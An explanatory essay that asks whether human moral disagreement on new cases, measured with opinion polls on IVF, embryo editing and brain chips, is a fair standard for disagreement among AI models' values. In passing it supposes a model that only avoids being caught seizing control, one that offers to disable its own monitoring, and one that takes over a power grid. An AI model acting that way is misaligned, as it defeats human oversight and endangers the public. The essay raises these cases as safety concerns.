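# Human moral disagreement on new cases as a standard for judging AI values

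## What does the comparison with human disagreement claim?

Two AI models can behave alike on thousands of ordinary requests and then differ on an unusual one. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as humans intend, often take this as a sign that training did not determine what the models value. The human comparison is an optimistic reply that uses the amount and kind of disagreement among people as the standard for judging disagreement among AI models. For example, neighbours who grew up in the same town agree that stealing is wrong, disagree strongly about editing an embryo's genes, and would mostly still trust each other with a spare key.

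Two imaginary models, A and B, illustrate the problem the reply has to address. Both refuse to help forge a signature and give straight answers about a risky drug dose. Then a widower asks for a chatbot that imitates his late wife, built from her private messages, and mentions that she would have hated the idea. Model A builds it and model B declines. This may have been a case that could have gone either way. The more worrying explanation is that A learned to avoid harming living people, while B learned to respect what people want, alive or dead. Almost everyone involved in an ordinary request is alive, so the two values produce the same answers and nobody notices the difference.

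That difference is not worrying in itself. But if training can leave it in place, training may also leave the difference between a model that is unwilling to take control away from people and one that is only unwilling to be caught trying, since the two behave identically while someone is watching.

### How a language model acquires its values

A language model begins as a very large collection of numbers set at random. In pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous amount of human text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue a sermon or a ransom note about equally well. It represents human moral concepts well but isn't particularly committed to any of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) that learning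 concepts like honesty this early makes them more likely to structure the model's motives, though he grants that a model can have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it.

Further training is supposed to supply the commitment. The developer writes a model specification, which describes how the model should behave. People or other models score answers against it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. But specifications have gaps, and their principles conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on models' stated and revealed preferences, points out that annotators and training algorithms then have to arbitrate, so ranking answers involves a good deal of discretion. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found over 70,000 requests on which twelve models diverged substantially, and they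 took high divergence as a sign of problems in the specifications.

Human disagreement also enters alignment training. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that human judgements enter at every stage, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system, and they count "plural and contested values" among the weak points. Training runs can also differ by chance, because they can start from different random numbers and use their examples in a different order.

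Let *f* and *g* be two rules that turn a situation into a verdict, and let *T* be the set of situations in training. If *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *T*, the two rules earn the same training score however much they differ outside *T*, so the score alone gives no reason to choose one over the other. Value underdetermination means that training, or an upbringing, fits several sets of values equally well, so it does not settle which one the learner ends up with. If training leaves twenty yes-or-no questions open, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations of answers, a little over a million.

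That count overstates the problem, because learning procedures strongly favour some rules over others, so the million combinations are far from equally likely. Carlsmith objects that the bare argument that too many rules fit the data would count against machine learning in general, yet machine learning systems often do reasonably well on inputs unlike their training data. Underdetermination therefore allows models to diverge, but researchers have to measure how much they do.

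A familiar case is a moral situation of a kind that the person or model encountered often while learning. A novel case is one unlike those, such as a case that a new technology creates. The same case can be familiar to one learner and novel to another. The trolley problem, where a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, is novel to someone hearing it for the first time but familiar to a model whose training text included thousands of essays on it. Extrapolation is applying what one learned from familiar cases to a novel case.

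A superhuman situation is one in which an AI has abilities, options or power that no person has had. An example would be an AI running as a million copies inside a country's banks and power stations. The case of the widower's chatbot is new to nearly everybody but gives nobody unusual power, so a model's response to it is poor evidence of what the same model would do in a superhuman situation.

### The argument, premise by premise

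Set out in full, the reply runs like this:

1. People who grew up in one culture mostly agree on familiar cases.
2. The same people diverge on novel cases.
3. They remain broadly trustworthy anyway.
4. So divergence on novel cases does not, by itself, show that someone is untrustworthy.

"Trustworthy" here means only that someone reliably refrains from serious harm and from seizing control, even when their moral verdicts differ from other people's. Someone whose view on embryo editing you think is wrong can easily meet this standard. The third premise needs the word "broadly" because some people commit murder and a few become dictators.

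Premises 1 to 3 are claims about people, and evidence could overturn any of them. If they hold, the conclusion follows, but it refutes only the general rule that anyone who diverges on novel cases cannot be trusted. Many people diverge on such cases and can still be trusted. A pessimist can limit the rule to AI, since people are not counterexamples to that version, but would then need to explain why divergence that is harmless in people is dangerous in AI.

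The pessimist can also give up on rules and say that divergence is *evidence* of untrustworthiness. This is a better position, and for humans we can calculate how strong that evidence could be. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of trustworthy people give at least one verdict on novel cases that most of their peers reject. Learning that someone has done this multiplies the odds that she is untrustworthy by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and by that much only if every untrustworthy person diverges too. Divergence is therefore very weak evidence of untrustworthiness if nearly all trustworthy people diverge. The corresponding percentage for AI models is unknown, because nobody has a set of models they know to be trustworthy on which to measure it.

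All this concerns only whether a model diverges from its peers, but the content of its verdict can be far more informative. A model that declines to build the widower's chatbot and a model that offers to disable its own monitoring have both diverged, but the second gives more reason to worry about the model's values.

The argument concludes that divergence among AI models does not prove danger, but it cannot show that the models are safe. Similarly, white gills do not prove that a mushroom is poisonous, because edible oyster mushrooms have them, but they do not prove that it is safe either, because death caps also have them. To conclude that the diverging models are safe, the optimist must also assume that disagreement among AI models stays within limits, as human disagreement does, and that it will continue to do so in superhuman situations.

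The outer limits of a group's disagreement are different from its spread. Spread is how often two members give different verdicts on the same case. The outer limits are the most extreme verdicts anyone in the group gives, however rarely. Premise 2 is about spread, but safety depends mostly on the outer limits. A village that splits evenly over the widower's chatbot has a large spread, though the worst response anyone there supports may be a rude letter to the company. If a thousand models agree on everything except that one of them would take over the power grid, their spread is tiny, but their outer limits include that takeover.

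Optimists have some support for the further premise. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who thinks human learning is the best guide to AI learning, argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that the range of minds developers are likely to build is small, because few learning methods work well and most of the data is human text. He also cites work in which researchers stitched together parts of models from separate training runs, which would be hard if each run produced a different way of representing the world. This is decent evidence that models with similar training resemble one another internally. It is weaker evidence about their verdicts on new cases, and weaker still about how far those verdicts are from anything a person would say, because similar models can all be wrong in the same way.

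On the other side, Carlsmith, who is not a pessimist by the standards of the field, grants that AIs are psychologically much more different from humans than humans are from one another. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls human kindness a "glorious accident". It suggests, as a guess, that our ancestors needed to predict one another and used their own brains as a template, which is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. If that is right, fellow feeling came from a shortcut that worked because everyone had the same sort of brain, which a language model does not have. Voudouris and colleagues add that the social norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate to people still do not constrain AI systems. These points do not refute the further premise,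 but they do mean that it needs an argument beyond the example of trustworthy people.

### Rebuttal, pass mark, proof of possibility

Parts of the argument appear in essays, blog posts and interviews, but no canonical paper states all of it. Writers use these parts for different purposes, which require very different amounts of evidence.

The least demanding use of the comparison is to rebut an inference. Carlsmith comes closest to this in an essay answering Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AIs with strange motives will lead to catastrophe. He notes that a program that sorts cat pictures has to get enough cases right, including enough unfamiliar ones. It does not have to match human judgement on every image, and human judgements will not all agree with one another anyway.

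Carlsmith then moves from cats to honesty. He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. To consider whether the second AI is dangerous, he describes two people, Bob and Sally, who both care about honesty and agree on basically every everyday case but differ on some far-fetched hypothetical ones. Suppose you trust Sally to be honest in some unusual situation. Carlsmith writes that you should "not necessarily" expect Bob to be problematically dishonest there because his concept is slightly different, though he allows that the difference is a source of uncertainty.

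This rebuttal works, and it comes about as close as anyone does to the four premises above. But it also relies on the reader's experience with people. We are relaxed about Bob because we have known many people like him, and people who are honest in everyday life seldom act monstrously in unusual cases. Nobody has comparable experience with schmonesty. Carlsmith claims only that the near-miss concept *may* overlap with honesty well enough where it matters, and he does so within a longer argument for AIs whose motives are alien but safe.

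A stronger claim is that models are good enough if they disagree no more than people do. Carlsmith comes close to this in a footnote. He argues that humans apply concepts like honesty differently and the concepts remain useful, so whatever safety comes from being human-like must tolerate some variation. He calls it "a quantitative question" whether that tolerance covers the variation in AI. This is a reason to measure the variation, but it doesn't endorse the human level as sufficient. Elsewhere in the essay, he says that standards of reliability should be radically higher for AIs that might destroy the world than for image models. Anyone setting such a standard would also have to specify which aspect of disagreement to compare, since models could match people's spread and still have much worse extremes. Societies have also learned to live with the human level of disagreement only among people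 of roughly human power.

The most ambitious use of the comparison offers people as proof that imperfectly specified values can be safe enough. Quintin Pope's *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) comes closest to being a source for this claim. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can.) Pope was answering people who judge AI training by evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use condoms. He replies that evolution produced a learning process and a reward system, not the values themselves, and that each person's values then formed from experience. Humanity evolved only once, but billions of people have each formed values through a slightly different learning process and environment, so each person is a separate data point on how learning produces values.

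Pope argues that the data points show people do not end up valuing reward itself. Most would not press a button that would flood them with pleasure but kill a beloved relative. They keep the values they picked up, which have a lot to do with what they found rewarding earlier in life. Someone who grew up loving dogs will probably not want a future without them, and Pope thinks great power would be very unlikely to change this, though he concedes that it depends on the person.

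This carries over to AI only if AI learning resembles human learning, which the plain rebuttal did not require. Pope argued on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the two are similar. He said that brains learn mostly by predicting their sensory input, with a smaller amount of learning from reward, and that language models learn mostly by predicting text, with a smaller amount of reward training. He also considered their starting states comparable, because genes lay out the structure of a newborn's cortex but put little specific behaviour into it, much as a developer sets up a network before training. One difference he mentioned is that human reward circuitry operates throughout life, while developers have usually added reward training at the end.

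The dog lover with great power is an untested thought experiment. The billions of data points are also less varied than one might expect from their number, since they all come from one species whose members grow up among other people. Pope concedes much of this. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he explicitly denies that looking at humans shows alignment to be easy, and admits that human learning covers a tiny region of the possible minds, which "greatly limits" what anyone can conclude about AI. He originally gave human learning about 60 percent of the weight in his evidence on how training shapes values, but later added a note that his weightings had shifted "quite a lot" towards current results in machine learning.

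## How much do people from one culture agree on familiar and on new cases?

American opinion data support weaker versions of the first two premises, that people from one culture mostly agree on familiar cases and diverge on new ones. Americans agree almost completely about a core of serious wrongs, but they disagree about many practices they have known all their lives. They split over some new technologies and hardly at all over others. Where they do split, much of the split consists of people who are undecided.

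### Everyday cases

The largest collection of ordinary moral judgements comes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe something they did and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 posts and about 11.3 million comments from 2018 to 2021. The cases are very familiar ones, such as splitting the rent, jumping a queue, or expecting a girlfriend to lint-roll their jacket.

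For each post, the researchers calculated the share of verdicts that went against the person at fault, giving more weight to comments with more upvotes. On average, 31 percent of the verdicts were negative. Negative verdicts were most common for cheating (45 percent) and lying (43 percent), somewhat less common for deliberate harm (39 percent), and least common for failing to do something that a friend or relative wanted (24 percent).

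The 31 percent is an average, so it doesn't measure how much readers disagreed with each other. If every post split its readers 31 to 69, two readers picked at random would agree with probability 0.31² + 0.69², or about 57 percent, which is not much better than tossing coins. If readers instead unanimously condemned 31 percent of the posts and unanimously cleared the rest, the average would be the same, but any two readers would always agree.

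To check their data, the researchers had 1,227 online workers judge 5,090 of the posts, with three or four people reading each one. The workers' verdicts correlated with Reddit's at 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. That is a fairly strong match, given that verdicts from so few people are noisy and that the researchers deliberately drew a third of the posts from those that had divided Reddit. Strangers evidently tend to lean the same way on these cases, though they are far from unanimous.

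The forum probably understates how much people agree on familiar cases in general. People post there because they are unsure whether they did wrong, so they don't ask about clear wrongs such as robbing a blind man. Yudkin and colleagues note that their study does not cover severe violations or bizarre cases. The forum is therefore useful for comparing people with language models on hard everyday questions, but it is a poor measure of how much morality people share.

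Opinion polls cover more of the range. Every May since 2001, Gallup has asked Americans whether various behaviours are morally acceptable or wrong. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that in May 2026, 83 percent accepted birth control and 74 percent accepted divorce. Extramarital affairs and human cloning were at the bottom of the list, and 89 percent condemned the least accepted behaviour. The sample was 1,001 adults, according to the Miami Herald, so small differences between items mean little.

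The项目 in the middle of the list are harder for the optimist to explain. Only 57 percent of people accept gambling, and the same share accept wearing fur. The death penalty is acceptable to 52 percent, and opinion on medical testing on animals is almost evenly split. People have gambled, worn fur and carried out executions for a very long time, so novelty can't explain their disagreement about these practices.

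One could defend the claim that people from one culture agree on familiar cases by arguing that the United States is too large and divided to count as one culture. Democrats are 55 percentage points more likely than Republicans to accept abortion, and Republicans are 43 points more likely than Democrats to accept the death penalty, though the parties barely differ on affairs or human cloning. Neighbours with the same upbringing presumably agree more than two random Americans do. But if "one culture" is defined so narrowly that everybody in it agrees about abortion, the claim becomes true by definition.

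### A survey that found much less agreement

Clearer Thinking, which makes free online tools for examining one's own reasoning, found far more disagreement. In *A Data-Driven Approach To Understanding Your Morality*, Over and Greenberg report that 359 Americans each rated about 130 of 323 scenarios on a slider from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral). On 77 percent of the scenarios, at least one person chose 0 and at least one other chose 5. Over and Greenberg conclude that even the least controversial scenarios were far from a consensus.

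In one of their most divisive scenarios, a car kills a person's dog, and the owner, having heard that dog meat is delicious, cooks the dog and eats it for dinner. Of the 118 people who rated this, 26 percent gave it the maximum and 8 percent gave it zero. The disagreement went along with differences in what people cared about generally. Over and Greenberg had used each person's ratings to estimate how much weight that person gave to various moral principles. The 45 people who gave weight to both impurity and social taboos rated the meal at 4.2 on average, while the 15 who gave no weight to either rated it at 1.5. These people live in one country and are all familiar with dogs, so this looks like a real difference in values.

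The 77 percent figure is much less alarming than it sounds. One person at each extreme is enough to produce it, so it reflects the range of the ratings and is a poor guide to how spread out they are. The range is also very sensitive to mistakes. Each scenario received roughly 144 ratings. If one rating in a hundred were a slip that landed on zero, the chance of at least one false zero on any given scenario would be 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 76 percent, so careless clicking could put a zero on most scenarios that everyone thinks are vile.

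Over and Greenberg raise this worry themselves. In another scenario, a borrower promises to repay a friend within 30 days while knowing it will take 90. One of 130 raters gave this a zero and the next lowest rating was 1.2, so that rater may well have misread the scale. Such mistakes cannot explain the result for the dog scenario, since 8 percent is too many, but they make it hard to tell from this survey how extreme sincere moral opinions get.

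Some of Over and Greenberg's own results also show near-unanimity. When they asked people to rate an anonymised account of a film producer raping an actress in her hotel room, the average was 4.9 out of 5, so at most 2 percent of raters could have answered zero. The slider measures how bad people think an act is, so two people who answer 3 and 5 count as far apart even though both think the act was wrong.

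### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) creates an embryo outside the body and implants it in the uterus. It is a useful test because pollsters asked about it before it first worked, just after, and again once it was routine.

*From Yuck to Yippee*, an article by Ronald Bailey in *Reason*, reports that a 1969 Harris poll found a majority of Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". During the 1970s the US government stopped federal funding for IVF research, and Congress considered outlawing the research. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born on 25 July 1978.

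Gallup telephoned 2,684 adults between 4 and 7 August. Kiefer reports in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that 93 percent had heard of the birth, 60 percent favoured the procedure and 28 percent opposed it. If they could not otherwise have a child, 53 percent said they would use it themselves, 36 percent said they would not and 11 percent didn't know.

The polls can't tell us how much of this apparent shift, over nine years or possibly ten days, came from people changing their minds, because Harris and Gallup asked different questions. Harris asked about God's will. Gallup gave a reason for each side, asking people whether they opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let couples have a child they could not otherwise have. Someone could think that the procedure was against God's will and still favour it for a childless couple.

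The evidence about IVF's safety had also changed. Kiefer mentions that before Brown's birth, medical experts disagreed about whether IVF could produce a normal baby, because it involves manipulating cells. Brown was born healthy, and newspapers widely reported it. People who had objected to IVF because they thought it would harm the children could now drop that objection without changing their values.

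By May 2024, 82 percent of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10 percent called it wrong, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. Even among people who attend religious services every week, 63 percent accepted it. A more recent survey had a similar result when it let people answer that IVF was "not a moral issue". Its researchers, quoted in BioEdge (2025), found that 78 percent chose either that answer or "morally acceptable", and 6 percent said it was wrong.

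In the same 2024 poll, however, Gallup asked about destroying frozen embryos left over from IVF, which is a common part of the practice. 49 percent found it acceptable and 43 percent did not. Since 82 percent accepted IVF itself, at least a quarter of Americans must accept IVF but object to destroying the embryos. Those views are consistent, because a clinic could create fewer embryos or keep the spares frozen. But they show that after 46 years of experience with IVF, Americans largely agreed that the procedure was acceptable and still disagreed about what people owe to an embryo.

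### Editing embryos and implanting brain chips

Many Americans have an opinion about editing an embryo's genes but few have any experience of it, which is roughly how things stood with IVF before Louise Brown was born. Pew Research Center's *Americans are closely divided over editing a baby's genes* (2022) reports results from a November 2021 survey of 10,260 adults (sample size from EU Reporter, 2022). Pew asked whether widespread gene editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease would be a good or bad idea for society. Thirty percent said good, 30 percent said bad and 39 percent were not sure.

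The number of undecided people depends heavily on how the pollster asks. When Pew asked the same people whether they would want such editing for their own baby, 48 percent said yes and 49 percent said no, so almost nobody was undecided. *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, describes an earlier Pew survey that asked whether editing to reduce a baby's lifetime risk of disease was an appropriate use of medical technology or took technology too far. In that survey, 60 percent called it appropriate and 38 percent said it took technology too far. Some of the difference may reflect the years between the surveys, and "good for society" isn't quite the same question as "appropriate". Still, a person with a firm view ought to give much the same answer to all of these questions.

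The purpose of the editing affects people's answers even more than the wording of the question. In that earlier survey, support rose to 72 percent when the aim was to treat a disease the baby would have at birth, and fell to 19 percent when the aim was enhancement. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about possibilities ahead for human enhancement* reports that in the 2021 survey, 71 percent favoured gene editing to treat a condition a person already has, and 74 percent opposed using it to make a baby more attractive. So Americans largely agree about editing to treat disease and editing for enhancement, but are divided over uses in between.

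Newer evidence suggests that opinion has not settled. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *HGE Topline Report* (2026), based on an October 2025 survey of 2,517 adults, describes public attitudes to human gene editing as uncertain, with most people seeing both benefits and drawbacks. The public may have to decide soon, because a New York startup, Origin Genomics, hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026).

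Choosing among embryos without editing them raises some of the same questions, and there is direct evidence that people's answers are unstable. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study of 1,467 Americans. Asked in the abstract, they favoured screening embryos for disease over screening for traits such as intelligence. But when they had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. The more likely explanation seems to be that many had never considered the question before they had to choose, though they may apply one standard to public policy and another to their own families.

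People disagree less about brain implants. In Pew Research Center's *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants*, from the same 2021 survey, 56 percent said that widespread use of chips for faster and more accurate thinking would be a bad idea for society, 13 percent said it would be a good idea, and 31 percent were not sure. For chips that would help paralysed people to move, 77 percent were in favour and 8 percent opposed. Both uses were new to nearly everybody, since just 5 percent had heard a lot about chips for enhancement, yet a clear majority of people with a view agreed about each use.

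### Facts, values and people who have not thought about it

Two people can give a pollster opposite answers for several reasons. They may expect different consequences, a factual disagreement that better information could end. They may agree on the consequences but disagree about whether the thing is right, which is moral disagreement. Or one or both may have no settled view and answer based on the wording, their mood or a guess. Only moral disagreement is direct evidence that people hold different values, which is the evidence we need when comparing AI values with human ones.

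Pew's questions on embryo editing partly separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about values. On the facts, 39 percent expected widespread editing to improve people's quality of life, 40 percent expected no real change and 18 percent expected things to get worse. Asked to choose between two statements closer to values, 52 percent said the idea was "meddling with nature" and crossed a line, while 46 percent said it was no different from other ways humans try to better themselves. Among the highly religious, 72 percent said it crossed a line, while 64 percent of the least religious chose the other statement. Different medical forecasts can't easily explain such a wide religious gap, though "meddling with nature" can also express a practical fear that something will go wrong.

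44 percent of the public had heard nothing about this use of gene editing. Of those people, 49 percent were unsure whether it was a good idea, compared with 26 percent of people more familiar with it. Religious commitment made almost no difference, with between 36 and 41 percent unsure at every level.

Any estimate of how much people disagree depends heavily on whether it includes the undecided. If a share *p* of the public approves of something and a share *q* disapproves, two people picked at random give opposite verdicts with probability 2*pq*. The table applies this formula to the polls, first counting everyone and then leaving out people who gave neither verdict. All figures are percentages.

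| Question | Approve | Disapprove | Neither | Pairs with opposite verdicts | The same, among people with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF, 1978 (Kiefer) | 60 | 28 | 12 | 34 | 43 |
| IVF, 2024 (Gallup) | 82 | 10 | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Destroying frozen embryos, 2024 (Gallup) | 49 | 43 | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Editing embryos to reduce disease, 2021 (Pew Research Center) | 30 | 30 | 39 | 18 | 50 |
| Brain chips for faster thinking, 2021 (Pew Research Center) | 13 | 56 | 31 | 15 | 31 |

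The public is almost evenly divided on embryo editing, yet only 18 percent of random pairs of people contradict each other, barely more than for IVF in 2024, which almost everyone accepts. The figure is this low because so many people are undecided. If they had to choose and split evenly, it would rise to 50 percent, and even if they all took the same side, it would reach about 41 percent.

The claim that people from one culture diverge on new cases can mean that they contradict one another or that many of them are unsure what to think. Uncertainty is less useful to the optimist, because a person who answers "not sure" about embryo editing is not an example of someone who reached a different moral verdict and remained trustworthy.

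### Does novelty cause the split?

People can also disagree widely about a familiar case. Americans have argued about abortion for generations, and nearly all of them have a view on it. *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, by Hogenboom-Jones, gives Gallup's figures for May 2026: 49 percent of Americans call abortion morally acceptable, 41 percent call it wrong and 8 percent think it depends on the situation. By the same formula as in the table, about 40 percent of random pairs give opposite verdicts, more than twice the figure for embryo editing.

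Americans overwhelmingly condemn human cloning, although none of them has met a human clone. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* puts acceptance at 7 percent in 2001 and 8 percent in 2025. Abortion, by contrast, is familiar but divisive, so novelty alone evidently does not determine whether people disagree about a case.

That consensus about cloning may be fragile, however. Most people probably haven't thought much about cloning, and agreeing with each other doesn't make their views any firmer. Bailey predicts in Reason that most people will accept cloning once the first healthy human clone is born, as they accepted IVF. If he is right, today's agreement is like that of 1969, when a majority thought test-tube babies were against God's will. Nobody has tested the prediction. Poll results have stayed flat for 25 years, but that isn't evidence for or against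 it, because no healthy human clone has been born.

Bailey's larger thesis is that technologies go "from yuck to yippee", with early revulsion giving way to a warm embrace. His examples are IVF, artificial insemination and contraception. He is an advocate of such technologies, and he has picked ones that won. Gallup's trends, which cover practices of many kinds, are less tidy:

- Acceptance of gay and lesbian relations rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022, then slipped to 62 percent by 2026.
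- Acceptance of research on stem cells from human embryos rose from a little over half in 2001 to 63 percent in 2025, and was 59 percent a year later.
- Acceptance of extramarital affairs has hardly moved, at 7 percent in 2001 and 8 percent in 2025.
- Acceptance of medical testing on animals fell from almost two thirds in 2001 to an even split.

Animal testing is the most interesting of these because it is a long-established practice that used to have the acceptance of a clear majority and no longer does. Acceptance of birth control also fell, from 90 percent to 83 percent in the year to May 2026, although it is still the most widely accepted behaviour on the list. By 2025 the gap between Democrats and Republicans had widened on 12 of the 20 behaviours and narrowed on only two.

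Comparing people who know a lot about a technology with people who know little gives equally mixed results. Pew asked about robotic exoskeletons, wearable machines that increase a person's strength. Among those who had heard at least a little about them, 48 percent thought their widespread use would be good for society and 23 percent bad. Among those who had heard nothing, 52 percent were unsure and the rest were evenly divided. But people who knew a lot about the algorithms that social media companies use to detect false information were more likely to call them bad (47 percent) than good (40 percent), while less knowledgeable people leaned towards approval. These comparisons don't show that learning about a technology changes anybody's mind, since enthusiasts may, for example, read more about exoskeletons.

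Opinion on embryo editing also stayed practically the same between 2016 and 2021. In 2016, 48 percent of Americans said they would want it for their own baby and 50 percent said they would not. However, Pew found that public awareness had not grown much in those years, so the technology was still about as unfamiliar in 2021 as it had been in 2016.

The history of IVF suggests that opinion on a new technology may converge when objections depend on its results or its unfamiliarity. Early opponents could object that IVF was unnatural, that it might harm children, or that it treated embryos wrongly. The birth of healthy children answered the worry about harm, and the complaint that IVF was unnatural seems to have lost most of its force as the procedure became ordinary. The objection about embryos did not depend on how the children turned out, and Americans are still split on it. If embryo editing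 follows the same pattern, a few healthy children would win over many people who now expect harm or have no opinion, but people who think editing is wrong regardless of the outcome would have no new reason to change their minds. This pattern comes from one technology, and the 1969 poll is too limited to show how many early opponents of IVF were worried about harm.

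## Why do people who learned the same morality apply it differently to new cases?

Children learn morality largely from cases, and in most cases several moral considerations support the same judgment. A child usually can't tell which of them made an act wrong, so two children can learn different principles from the same upbringing without anyone noticing. The difference appears when those considerations support different judgments in a new case.

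### Harm and consent

In a hypothetical town, every harmful act lacks the victim's consent, and every harmless act has the consent of everyone involved. Stealing a bicycle is harmful and nonconsensual, and selling one is neither. Of three people who grow up there, Harriet comes to judge acts only by harm, Colin only by consent, and Beth by both equally.

Let *H* be 1 if an act harms someone and 0 if it doesn't. Let *N* be 1 if someone affected did not consent and 0 if everyone did. Each of the three gives an act the score

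*W* = *aH* + (1 − *a*)*N*

where *a* is the weight that person puts on harm: 1 for Harriet, 0 for Colin and ½ for Beth. They call an act wrong if *W* is above ½ and acceptable if it is below ½, and they can't decide if it is exactly ½. In every familiar case *H* equals *N*, so *W* equals *H* whatever *a* is. Years of praise and scolding would tell nobody, including Harriet, what her *a* was.

Then the local hospital keeps some blood left over from a patient's routine test and uses it for anonymous research without asking him. He never finds out and nothing bad happens to him. Here *H* is 0 and *N* is 1, so *W* is 1 − *a*.

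| Case | *H* | *N* | Harriet | Colin | Beth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a bicycle | 1 | 1 | 1, wrong | 1, wrong | 1, wrong |
| Selling a bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0, acceptable | 0, acceptable | 0, acceptable |
| Using leftover blood without asking | 0 | 1 | 0, acceptable | 1, wrong | ½, undecided |
| A bare-knuckle fight between willing adults | 1 | 0 | 1, wrong | 0, acceptable | ½, undecided |

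The weights don't have to differ by much. Someone with *a* = 0.51 and someone with *a* = 0.49 have almost the same values but give opposite verdicts on the blood.

Beth would tell a pollster that she was not sure, as many people did in the polls on embryo editing. Some of them may have thought about the question and still be unsure because, like Beth, they have settled values that weigh equally on both sides of this case. More information about the hospital's research would not help her decide.

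Some cases in real upbringings separate harm from consent. A girl borrows her sister's jumper, returns it in perfect condition and still gets told off for not asking. In terms of the formula, she has learned that 1 − *a* is greater than ½, which rules out both Harriet's weights and Beth's. Value underdetermination remains only where nobody's upbringing included such a correction.

The example also suggests why novelty alone does not predict disagreement. Suppose someone hacks a stranger's brain implant to cause him pain. Nobody in the town has ever seen a brain implant, but *H* and *N* are both 1, so everyone condemns the hacker. People disagree about cases in which only some of the considerations that usually occur together are present. Such cases can be old, and abortion has probably always been one of them.

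### Train lines that share a stretch of track

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, applies the same idea to whole moral systems. He starts from the statistical fact that people with strong arms tend to have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip.

Alexander thinks the concept of happiness works like this too. A child hears her parents call a millionaire with a loving family happy and a prisoner in chronic pain sad. She may have learned that happiness means being satisfied with your life, or that it means feeling a lot of positive emotion, because the examples fit both. If she then hears about a Finn who is very satisfied but feels little positive emotion, and a Costa Rican for whom the reverse is true, she will have an opinion about which of them is happier. Alexander guesses that her opinion comes from random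 variation in how her concept first formed. Two people's concepts might agree on 99.9 percent of questions, so they might never realise that the concepts differed.

Utilitarians (who want to maximise well-being), religious believers and people who live by strict rules all endorse ordinary moral behaviour such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. But Alexander says that, if followed far enough, utilitarianism would have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have us spend all our time singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares this to the trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. It doesn't matter which line you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, on the other side of the map.

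Alexander compares moral views to train lines that share a route and then diverge. He prefers this to the comparison with arm and grip strength, because the person with the best grip still has a pretty good arm. From a religious point of view, by contrast, a universe of euphoric nervous tissue is an abomination, not the second-best outcome. If he is right, a difference in values too small to show up in ordinary life can lead to verdicts that horrify the other side, so we can't count on small differences in values to always produce small differences in verdicts.

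Alexander also finds this split in himself. His moral intuitions amount to following the Red Line and the Green Line at once, so when the lines diverge, either destination feels awful to him. For example, he thinks utilitarianism works well enough while creating people is hard. If it became easy, utilitarians would have to choose between creating as many people as possible and creating none, and both seem awful to him. Beth, by contrast, was undecided because her two considerations cancelled out.

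The essay contains no data on moral judgement, and the train map is too simple. Alexander calls everyday morality "mostly uncontroversial", which is hard to reconcile with how divided Americans are over the death penalty. His extreme destinations also come from following a single principle to its end, which few people do. One reader replied that we manage to behave morally because cases with no acceptable answer are rare, and that we should try to keep them rare. I think that is mostly how people have coped, but new technologies create such cases whether or not anyone wants them.

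### Grue, quus and the shape of a dax

If the examples people learn from never determine how to judge a new case, it is surprising that people agree about new cases as often as they do. Philosophers noticed this puzzle long before language models existed.

Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of the same evidence fitting conflicting generalizations in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Something is "grue" if people examine it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these imply different colors for emeralds that people first examine after the date. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue".

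Saul Kripke made a similar point about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His example is a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. He defines "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so everything she has calculated fits both plus and quus. Asked for 68 plus 57, she says 125, but Kripke argues that no fact about her past answers or her state of mind shows that she meant plus all along. He reads Wittgenstein as solving this by looking at the community, though many philosophers dispute that reading. We say that she means addition because her answers agree with ours, and this practice works only because people who have seen the same examples tend to continue in the same way. On this view, that agreement comes from shared human reactions, and the examples alone would not produce it.

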